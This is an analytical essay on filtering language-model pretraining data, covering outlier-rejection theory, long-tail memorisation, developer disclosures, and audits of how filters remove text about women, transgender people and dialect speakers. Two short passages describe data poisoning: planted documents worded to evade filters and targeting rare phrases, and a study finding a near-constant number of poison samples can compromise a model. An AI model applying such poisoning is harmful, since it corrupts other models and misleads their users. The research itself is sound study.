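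Other odd text was planted to change the model's behaviour. This is contamination in the statistician's sense and should clearly be removed, but it is hard to find. Anscombe's calculations treat blunders as random, whereas someone who plants text can post many copies and word them to pass the filter. Robust estimators can tolerate a minority of bad data when the good majority is relevant to the same estimate, but a planted document can target a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so there is no good data on that phrase to outweigh it.

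The remaining odd text, such as dialect, testimony of abuse and specialist science, is true but rare. It resembles the very tall employee in Anscombe's example, whose height an analyst might leave out to improve an average. That reason doesn't apply to training text, because nobody is computing an average. Anscombe's remark about farm yields fits better, since a huge harvest counts in full towards what the farm produced. Bernoulli's rule, to reject an observation only for a known cause, also favours keeping this text.

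### Why the text alone often doesn't reveal the cause

Text often poses the same problem as Edgeworth's reading of 73, which could have been a mistake or an ordinary total. Phonetic spelling can be dialect or bad typing. A survivor's account of abuse and a pornographic page may contain the same blocklisted words. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, makes the general point that during training, a mislabelled or low-quality example can look exactly like a useful example from a rare group.

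Some filters treat distance from the middle as a sign of bad text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one that counts how common each token is in the corpus, calculates the average and spread of these frequencies for each document, and discards the documents furthest from the median on either measure. This catches a lot of rubbish, such as pages of blank lines and long lists of nouns.

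They then added Chinese Wikipedia articles to an English corpus. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English, the filter put nearly all of it in the most extreme tenth of documents. Above 20%, it put only about 10% of the Chinese text there, the share expected by chance. The result changed because there were enough articles to make Chinese tokens common, not because the articles were better written. Similarly, adding a second reading of 60 kept Chauvenet's rule from rejecting the first.

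Seo and colleagues count this as an advantage. They argue that a model can't learn Chinese from a handful of pages, so a small amount of Chinese is noise, and the filter stops removing it once there is enough to learn from. But whether a model can learn a language depends on the amount of text in that language, while the filter responds to that text's share of the corpus. Their corpus had about 6 billion tokens. If Chinese made up one per cent of Dolma's three trillion tokens, that would be 30 billion tokens, five times their whole corpus, and a filter based on shares would presumably still flag it.

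Seo and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out outliers risks discarding minority languages and highly technical papers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 9.2 across 20 benchmarks when trained on their filtered text and 5.8 when trained on unfiltered text, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On symbolic problems, however, the model trained on unfiltered text did best, scoring 13.2 against 11.1 for the model trained on their filtered text. A model trained on text from an older filter, which discards documents that a small language model predicts unusually well or badly, scored only 7.9. The researchers suspect that the filters removed small pockets of useful mathematics and code.

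Information from outside the text can help. A developer may know that a site publishes court records, or that a faulty program mangled one batch of pages. Bernoulli wanted this kind of independent evidence before he would reject a reading. Most of the filters described so far score each page or sentence by itself, without using such evidence.

### Feldman's long-tail theory

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that rare examples can add a good deal to a model, even when the learner has only one example of a kind. Discarding them could therefore make the model worse. Feldman was trying to explain why neural networks memorise odd and even mislabelled training examples, which textbooks treated as a fault.

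Feldman studied classification, in which a learner sees examples with labels and has to label new ones. He measured memorisation by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation of an example = P(correct on it after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it).

A high value means that the learner couldn't have worked out the label from the rest of the data.

The theory makes several assumptions. Each class consists of many subpopulations, as "bird" covers many species in many poses. Their frequencies have a long tail, so many subpopulations are rare, but together the rare ones make up a substantial part of the data. The learner isn't told in advance how common each one is. It can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one member, and learning that member's label helps it label the others in that subpopulation.

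In a dataset of *n* examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around 1/*n*, so more cases will probably turn up later, and memorising the example will help with them. Others are so rare that memorising the example is almost useless. The learner can't tell from one example which kind it has. Ignoring all such examples would lose the useful ones, so the best policy is to memorise them all.

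Feldman calculated how much a learner's error rate rises if it ignores examples that are the only one of their kind. The calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these subpopulations accounts on average for about 0.47/50,000 of future cases, so together they account for about 8%. A learner that ignores these examples and guesses among ten classes still gets a tenth of those cases right, so its error rate rises by about 7 percentage points, on top of the roughly 15% that even the best learner would get wrong.

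A filter that deletes these examples does the same harm, since the learner can't then memorise them. But the theory doesn't justify keeping every odd example. If a mislabelled picture of a robin sits among hundreds of correctly labelled robins, the learner can infer the right label from the others, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. Deleting odd examples also does negligible harm if almost no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/*n*.

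### How well the theory has held up

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because retraining a model without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. To score how strongly each image was memorised, they compared the models that had seen it with those that hadn't. About 32% of the training images had high memorisation scores. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random 32%.

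That is a small difference, perhaps because the memorised images included useless and mislabelled ones as well as rare ones. Another of their results fits the theory more closely. They found 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, for which accuracy depended heavily on particular memorised training images, and for 1,298 of these it depended on just one. As the theory predicts, memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary little and have many examples per class.

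Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found the same pattern in text. In a set of film reviews, removing the 30% that their model had memorised most lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The memorised reviews tended to be atypical, such as negative ones that began by praising the film's promise. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that suppressed memorisation during training on images. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples, while its accuracy on more common classes sometimes improved.

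Removing a rare example may also reduce accuracy on more than similar examples. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up three handwritten digits and included some unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once. Networks that were designed to process each image separately and that memorised these characters could add up new combinations containing two of them. The paper's proof covers only a simple linear model, and it is unclear how far the effect extends to language.

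Language models do memorise rare text. In an experiment in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorised, and 17 of the 20 most memorised contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The experiment doesn't show that memorising these documents helped the model with anything else. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

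A group that supplies 0.67% of a trillion-token corpus still supplies 6.7 billion tokens, far more than a single example. Feldman's argument applies much better to a fact, a disease or a turn of phrase that appears once or a few times. A filter can remove these entirely without noticeably changing the totals.

The same sensitivity to a few examples can also be a weakness. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a roughly fixed number of malicious documents could compromise a model, regardless of the size of its training set.

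### When the text is unwanted because it is accurate

All the rejection rules from Peirce onwards assume that a bad reading misrepresents the thing being measured. Harmful text often doesn't misrepresent anything. A protocol for growing a dangerous virus would be much less useful to an attacker if the crucial steps were wrong. A filter for weapons knowledge therefore works best when it removes the accurate documents, and it could leave in many of the mistaken ones, so it can't be justified as a way of removing errors.

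Much toxic text is also accurate in a sense, since an insult on a forum is a correct record of how somebody wrote. A developer who deletes it from the training data does so because the model shouldn't write that way, which is a decision about what the model is for.

Anscombe's insurance argument is a sensible way to frame these cases, because he allowed that other measures of loss could replace variance. The premium would then be the useful knowledge the model loses, and the protection would be the harm that filtering prevents. But Anscombe could measure both in squared error, and there is no agreed way to weigh worse answers for virology students against a slightly smaller chance of an epidemic. The people who get worse answers may also not be the people who benefit. And the size of the benefit depends on what users try to do with the model and what other safeguards it has, which a developer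 can't learn from the corpus.

Anscombe's requirement to report what was left out is also harder to meet with training text. A scientist can print the rejected readings beside the average, and a sceptical reader can recalculate it with them included. Dodge and colleagues did something similar when they released C4 with and without the blocklist applied. But a developer who deletes instructions for making weapons can't publish the deleted pages for others to check, because that would release the information the filter was meant to withhold.

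## What do the filters in use remove, and whose text goes with it?

The companies that build the leading models rarely publish how their filters work, how much text they remove or how often they make mistakes, though they could do so even when they can't publish the deleted pages. Most of the evidence about whose text is removed comes from outside researchers, who run publicly available filters on samples of the web and count what the filters remove.

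### What developers disclose

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists five current safeguards meant to keep people from using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The five are pretraining filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release.

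Companies write little about filtering in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI gave it three sentences in the card for GPT-5 (2025). It said it filtered data for quality and risk, reduced the amount of personal information, and used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that checks text for prohibited content, to help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive material. The 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has nearly the same paragraph, but it leaves out the Moderation API and changes "help prevent" to "help prevent or reduce". Neither paragraph gives a threshold, an amount removed or an error rate, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI changed the filter or only the wording.

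OpenAI also filled in a form under the European Union's AI Act for its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of the form's three brackets, and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic lists "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not specify in that passage what the classifiers looked for.

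Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, has published much more about its data, but hardly any of it concerns safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* has one paragraph on safety filtering. Reflection removed near-duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information. Reflection promises that future filters will target individual harms, which suggests that the filter it used did not.

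The same report describes quality filtering in detail. Reflection's rules cut its English web text from 47.0 trillion tokens to 14.9 trillion, and a classifier then cut it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection even tested its filter for blank pages in scanned documents, which had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5% and wrongly removed 0.06% of good pages. The report gives no such figures for pages removed as unsafe.

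Reflection also found that standard quality rules can remove a great deal of good text. It took the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam and applied the usual versions of the rules DeepMind devised for Gopher. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all.

Developers used to describe their filters more fully. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and concluded that interest in pretraining filters had fallen as developers turned to post-training. Its table lists ten models whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. GPT-4 is also among the ten, although OpenAI did disclose that it had removed erotic content, so the count is probably a little too high.

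The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Someone who wants to plant text in a corpus could word it to avoid a published blocklist, and a good data recipe is commercially valuable. But these reasons apply much less to publishing an error rate or a count of removed pages by subject.

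Outsiders have particular reason to want those figures because filtering training data is "deceptively difficult", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The difficulties it lists include filtering errors, the number of languages on the web, cultural bias and the fact that whether text is harmful often depends on context. A general assurance that filtering was rigorous doesn't address any of these.

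### Text by a group and text about it

An auditor can ask who wrote the deleted text or whom it describes, and the answers may differ. A search for the word "transgender" can find a newspaper report on a transgender politician, whoever wrote it, but won't find a transgender woman's blog about gardening.

Dodge and colleagues examined both for C4's blocklist. For text about groups, they measured how strongly identity words were associated with deletion. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "lesbian", were among the most strongly associated. They read some of the deleted pages containing these words and found that a sizeable minority were neither sexual nor offensive.

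Web pages seldom reveal who wrote them, so a study of the blocklist's effect on different groups used a statistical model that estimates a text's dialect from its wording. The blocklist removed pages classified as African American English or Hispanic-aligned English far more often than pages classified as white-aligned English. Dialect is an imperfect guide to identity. Many Black Americans write online in standard English, and the model can't identify their pages as theirs, so the result is more about dialects than about the people who might use them.

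Toxicity classifiers can acquire a similar bias from their training labels. Sap and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that raters were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and that classifiers trained on such labels reproduced the pattern. Raters labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect of the tweet or the likely race of its author. A classifier that sees only the text lacks this context. Soldaini and colleagues are among the few developers to have checked their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

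Quality filters also favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and used it to score articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores didn't track other measures of quality, such as factual reliability for news sources or prizes for books. Part of the difference may come from the students' topics, but a filter that prefers some topics still removes more of some students' work.

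Lucy and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, had better information about authors because they used pages where website owners describe themselves. They extracted each owner's occupation, interests and location, then tested ten quality and language filters. Some quality classifiers acted like subject filters, so a site's chance of being kept depended on its owner's occupation. Some language filters, which developers use to keep only English pages, missed English written in certain parts of the world.

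A language filter usually runs early and removes a great deal of text, and it also limits what later audits can find. Both audits described below first used a language detector to keep only English pages, so they missed any English that the detector failed to recognise.

### How often seven filters remove mentions of women and men

After their survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same web pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They searched the pages for people's names and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, to get each person's gender and origin. They divided the people into Western and "post-colonial", a label that also covered minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

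An average sample contained 128,025 mentions of people they could identify. The filters removed these shares of them:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
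| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, and for Dolma's classifier the ratio was three to one. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that toxicity filters systematically reduce the representation of women. But Perspective removed almost nothing at the 0.8 threshold they chose, and its difference between Western women and Western men was only four or five mentions per sample.

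C4's blocklist also has little effect on the overall mixture, lowering women's share of all mentions in an average sample from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on WebText removes far more text and raises women's share to 24.7%. A developer who worried only about the toxicity filter would therefore miss the step that changes the balance most. The size of that change depends on the quality threshold, which Stranisci and Hardmeier set themselves, so it may differ in a real corpus.

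The loss among women is more concentrated than the averages show. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common before filtering. For men, the occupations in the removed mentions were much like those before filtering. Much of the difference between women and men may therefore come from pornography, which developers intend to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing it isn't necessarily bad, but the filters also remove other sentences about the same women.

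Different filters remove different kinds of text. C4's blocklist mostly matched sexual words. The slur list's five most common matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so it could remove a page on the history of slavery or a biography that mentions whom somebody married. The three toxicity classifiers also differed in which sentences they flagged. Dolma's flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 2,155, including only 36% of those Dolma's flagged.

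This method covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, most of whom are Western and male. It also counts text about people, so it can't show whether the filters removed more writing by women.

### A closer look at flagged sentences

In June 2026 Stranisci and colleagues published an audit that covered more kinds of identity. They again started with about 103,000 English pages from the August 2024 snapshot, but searched them for gender and nationality terms as well as people's names. They tested C4's blocklist, the Hatebase slur list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model retrained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

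They report that the filters flagged these shares of sentences mentioning each group:

| Group mentioned | C4's blocklist | Slur list | Dolma's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% |

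HateBERT flagged less than 1% of every group at its default threshold, so it had almost no influence on the results.

The blocklist flagged mentions of transgender people much more often than mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people, while the slur list flagged mentions of cisgender people more often. Stranisci and colleagues attribute the slur list's result to its focus on insults aimed at other groups. Another possibility is that sentences about cisgender people more often contain harmless phrases that are on the slur list, such as "married to".

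These percentages are much higher than the rates at which the filters would remove text from the web. The later audit calculated its group rates from 72,659 sentences that, according to its description of the method, at least one filter had already flagged. A rate of 76.8% therefore doesn't mean that the blocklist would delete three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted all mentions of the people they could identify and found that the same blocklist removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of those mentions.

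Selecting sentences this way can also create a difference between groups. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of group A and 1,000 of group B. The blocklist flags 20 of each, and the other filters flag another 20 mentions of group A but only 6 of group B. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist's share is then 20 out of 40 for group A, or 50%, and 20 out of 26 for group B, or 77%. These shares are close to the audit's figures for cisgender and transgender people, even though the blocklist in this example flags both groups at the same rate. The same selection could also hide a real bias. If every filter flagged group B twice as often as group A, the blocklist's share of flagged sentences would be the same for both groups.

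The published rates also don't fit the description of how the sentences were selected. If every sentence had a flag from at least one of the four filters, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender people but only 77.3% for cisgender people, so at least 22.7% of the cisgender sentences had no flag. The two groups may therefore have been selected differently. Leaving out the unflagged cisgender sentences would raise the blocklist's rate for the rest to at least 62.7%, which could halve the gap. The totals don't match either, since the flagged and unflagged sets add up to 329,869 sentences but the combined set contains 308,308.

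The audit's conclusion about women has better support than its conclusion about transgender people. Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures for all mentions independently show that C4's blocklist removes more text about women. Dodge and colleagues' finding on words such as "gay" makes a bias against text about transgender people plausible, but the audit can't establish how large it is. A better estimate would require counting all sentences that mention transgender people, flagged or not, with a separate count for pornography. If most of the flagged sentences came from pornographic sites, the filter would mainly be working as intended, but if they came from health advice or personal accounts, removing them would be a serious mistake.

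### The near-total flagging of Central America

C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the audit's sentences about Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme the researchers used. They don't report how many sentences about the region they tested, but there must have been at least 458, because no smaller number could produce all seven percentages reported for it, which cover the four filters and three other systems. For example, a share that rounds to 0.2% couldn't come from fifty sentences, because one sentence would already be 2%.

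The selection of flagged sentences, not a tiny sample, explains most of this result. The slur list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT together flagged at most 8.7% of the Central American sentences, so if every sentence in the set had at least one flag, the blocklist must have flagged at least 91.3%. The 99.3% figure mainly shows that when any filter flagged a sentence about Central America, the sentence almost always contained a word on the sexual blocklist.

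Several hundred sentences may also be much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a few pornographic sites that repeat the same nationality in hundreds of titles could produce this pattern. Stranisci and colleagues accounted for similarity between sentences from the same page when they measured how far the filters agreed, but their margins of error for the group rates treat each sentence as independent. Counting the websites that the Central American sentences came from would be a simple way to check whether a few sites produced the pattern.

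Other groups really are small. The percentages for people who are genderfluid or gender non-conforming are consistent with a group of 55 sentences, and those for Eastern Europe with a group of 63. With 63 sentences, the blocklist's rate of 76.2% for Eastern Europe has a margin of error from about 64% to 85%, even if every sentence is independent.

### What two readers would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues asked the students in their audit whether they would remove the filter-flagged text, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. The students, who were not asked whether the text was toxic, would have kept 88.5% of it. The questions suit a developer's decision better than a toxicity label does, because a rude sentence may still be worth keeping. But asking people to name a harm from removal may also encourage them to find one.

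The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences. Two people who both keep most of what they read will often agree by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa was 0.46, which implies that the students would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. They disagreed on 75 of the 500 sentences. If they removed sentences at similar rates, each removed about 83, and roughly 46 of those were removed by both. They therefore agreed fairly well that most of the text should stay, but less well on which sentences to remove.

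The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). Other reasons were that it expressed a political viewpoint (54), represented a group (37) or was first-person testimony (16). The two largest categories for removal were sentences that treated sex workers as commodities (41) and sentences that invited risky behaviour (35).

Some of the students' judgements are hard to reconcile. They wanted to remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers, but keep one for call girls in Hyderabad because a sex worker might otherwise feel unrepresented. None of the four filters had flagged either advertisement. A developer who filters out spam would probably delete both, so the students' wish to keep a sentence doesn't show that a model would learn anything useful from it.

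More annotators would help, especially from the groups the text describes. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass and want a more diverse set of annotators. Even so, the students' comments identify a drawback of filtering that the usual toxicity labels leave out, because a rater who decides only whether a sentence is rude doesn't have to consider what the model would lose without it.

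### What the filters leave in

Filters that remove harmless text can also miss harmful text. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Guardrails are models that screen users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences as unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4.2%.

Intellectual property accounted for 34.7% of the unsafe labels from Meta's Llama-Guard, and privacy for 33.9%. The four filters, designed to find slurs, abuse or sexual language, had little chance of catching these. Developers usually handle personal information in a separate step, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Dolma. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of toxicity filters than about a whole pipeline.

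The guardrail MD-Judge classed 2,948 of the unflagged sentences as toxic or as harmful in how they represented people. The slur list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT are all meant to catch this kind of text, but a word list is bound to miss hatred expressed in ordinary words, and the two classifiers had scored these sentences below their thresholds.

A guardrail's flag doesn't prove that a sentence is harmful. The two students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guardrails flagged, slightly more than of those the filters flagged. If that rate applied to the 2,948 sentences MD-Judge flagged, people would want to remove only about 256 of them. The rate may not apply, given how the researchers chose the 500 sentences the students reviewed. The researchers also used the guardrails for an unusual task, giving them sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them into a chatbot.

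In one disputed sentence, the writer accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners to win votes. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. An annotator objected that removing it would also remove a political point of view. Whether the filters should have flagged it depends on whether the developer wants the model to know how people make this argument.

Quality filters don't substitute for toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two and found that both kept mentions flagged by the toxicity filters at a higher rate than text overall. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all text and 90.5% of flagged text, while the one based on WebText kept 55% and 69.3%. The WebText filter therefore raised the share of flagged text in the corpus by about a quarter. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that text with high toxicity scores often has high quality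 scores.

Llama-Guard also assigned 6.7% of the unflagged sentences it classified as unsafe to its indiscriminate weapons category, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. None of the four filters looks for such text, although some of these sentences may be news reports rather than instructions.

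## Does removing text about a group change how a model treats that group?

Audits count the sentences a filter removes, but those counts don't show whether a model trained on the remaining text handles a group's language worse or writes about the group differently. The most direct tests date from 2021 and 2022 and used models far smaller than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

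Many of these tests measure *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts a text. Loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is *e* to the power of the loss, so adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

### Models trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. They used Perspective to delete every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. All three thresholds are below the range Perspective's documentation recommends. C4 had already gone through its blocklist, and only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more, so more than 99% of the documents the strictest filter deleted had scored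 below 0.5.

Filtering made the models less toxic. Each model was given harmless opening words and generated 25 continuations. With the strictest filter, the chance that at least one continuation scored as toxic fell from 44% to 17%. The filter also raised the loss on C4 documents with toxicity scores below 0.1 from 2.30 to 2.47, and on those scoring 0.5 or more from 2.62 to 3.52.

The loss rose more on text about some groups than others. The model trained on C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for the women. It also raised the loss more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted that text best. These sentences came from an encyclopedia, so the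 higher loss can't be explained simply by the model getting worse at predicting abusive text.

The pattern was similar for dialect. Before the extra filtering, tweets in African American English had a loss of 5.53, against 4.77 for tweets in white-aligned English, so their perplexity was about twice as high. Filtering widened the gap, but Welbl and colleagues show the size of these group effects only in a chart, without exact figures.

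The experiment did not include a model trained on a random 22% of C4, so some of the damage may come from having less text. A smaller corpus could hurt a rare dialect more than a common one, whatever the filter removed. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller corpora, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Steering a trained model away from toxicity

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium less toxic after OpenAI had already trained it. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites both studies as evidence about cleaning training data, but Xu and colleagues never filtered a pretraining corpus.

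One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Another, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generated text. A third, GeDi, combined the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. The last method generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

PPLM multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets in white-aligned English by 2.1, and that of harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim" by 4.3. With GeDi, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times as the intervention was strengthened. The 400-fold gap is a poor guide to ordinary use, because strong GeDi settings make perplexity very high on all text. At GeDi's default setting, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a setting a hundred times weaker.

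Crowdworkers also compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The modified models tended to go off topic, more so when the opening was in African American English. This comparison is better evidence about behaviour than perplexity is, though it covers only 50 openings in each dialect.

A pretraining filter gives a model less of a dialect to learn from, whereas these methods make a model less likely to produce a dialect it has already learned. Three of the four leave its parameters unchanged, so a developer could switch them off and get the original behaviour back, which isn't possible with a pretraining filter once the model exists. Both approaches depend on people's toxicity labels, which are biased against African American English, so their effects on the dialect can have the same cause. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's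 name as a sign of toxicity.

### How OpenAI corrected a filter's effect on women

The clearest demonstration involves images rather than text. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, which generates pictures from written prompts. Staff trained classifiers on a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category, then improved them by labelling images the classifiers were likely to get wrong.

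The filter thresholds favoured recall, on the grounds that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on all the images and the other on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI gave no counts.

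It suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Every image had a caption, so the staff could check how the filters had changed word frequencies. "Woman" had become 14% less common in the captions and "man" 6% less common.

If the two words had been equally common at first, that shift would have lowered "woman" from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. This seems too small to explain the near-disappearance of female chief executives on its own. The filters may have removed pictures of women in business at a higher rate, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance, but the published results don't show which.

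OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images are then cats, and doubling the weight of every dog image restores the balance.

Nobody knew the removal rate for each kind of real image, so the staff estimated it. They drew equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to guess which dataset each came from. The weight of an image was then

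P(original | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the original dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In terms of the earlier formula for a group's share, this weight estimates (1 − *R*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the removal rate for that kind of image and *R* is the rate for the whole dataset. In the cats and dogs example, *R* is 62.5%, so dogs get a weight of 1.5 and cats get 0.75.

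The classifier had to be fairly crude. A very accurate one could learn the filter's exact rule and predict that the filter would keep every remaining image. Those images would then all get the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect. A cruder classifier groups a remaining picture of a woman with similar pictures that the filter removed, and so gives it more weight.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights, and on the prompts that had shown bias, its images became much closer to the unfiltered model's. Reweighting only offsets the bias the filter added, so the original model's preference for male executives would remain. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next version, again mentions sexualised images of women and possible bias in the filter's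 classifier.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No developer seems to have published a comparison of a current large language model trained with and without a toxicity filter and tested on dialect, gender, disability, religion and region. *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran filters on African American English from social media, song lyrics and dialogue, but audits like this examine the data rather than a model's later behaviour.

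The closest recent test, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), examined quality filters. It compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of data. The models were tested on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype, such as that Italians are lazy, and the other contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

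Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another, with overlapping margins of error in both cases. A stricter filter, which kept the 3% of documents that looked most educational, lowered the second corpus's CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%. The same corpus's StereoSet score fell by only 2 points, and the margins of error again overlapped.

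Random variation makes small differences hard to interpret. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that learned from the same data but started from different random seeds, which change the initial parameters and the order of the data. The standard deviations of their CrowS-Pairs scores, in percentage points, were:

| Stereotypes about | Same data, different seeds | Different data |
|---|---|---|
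| Disability | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Nationality | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Race | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Religion | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Gender | 1.3 | 2.8 |

For disability, nationality and race, changing the training data made no more difference than changing the random seed. The data seems to have mattered more for religion and gender, although the two sets of models also differed in size. Researchers who train only one model with a filter and one without could easily mistake chance for an effect of the filter.

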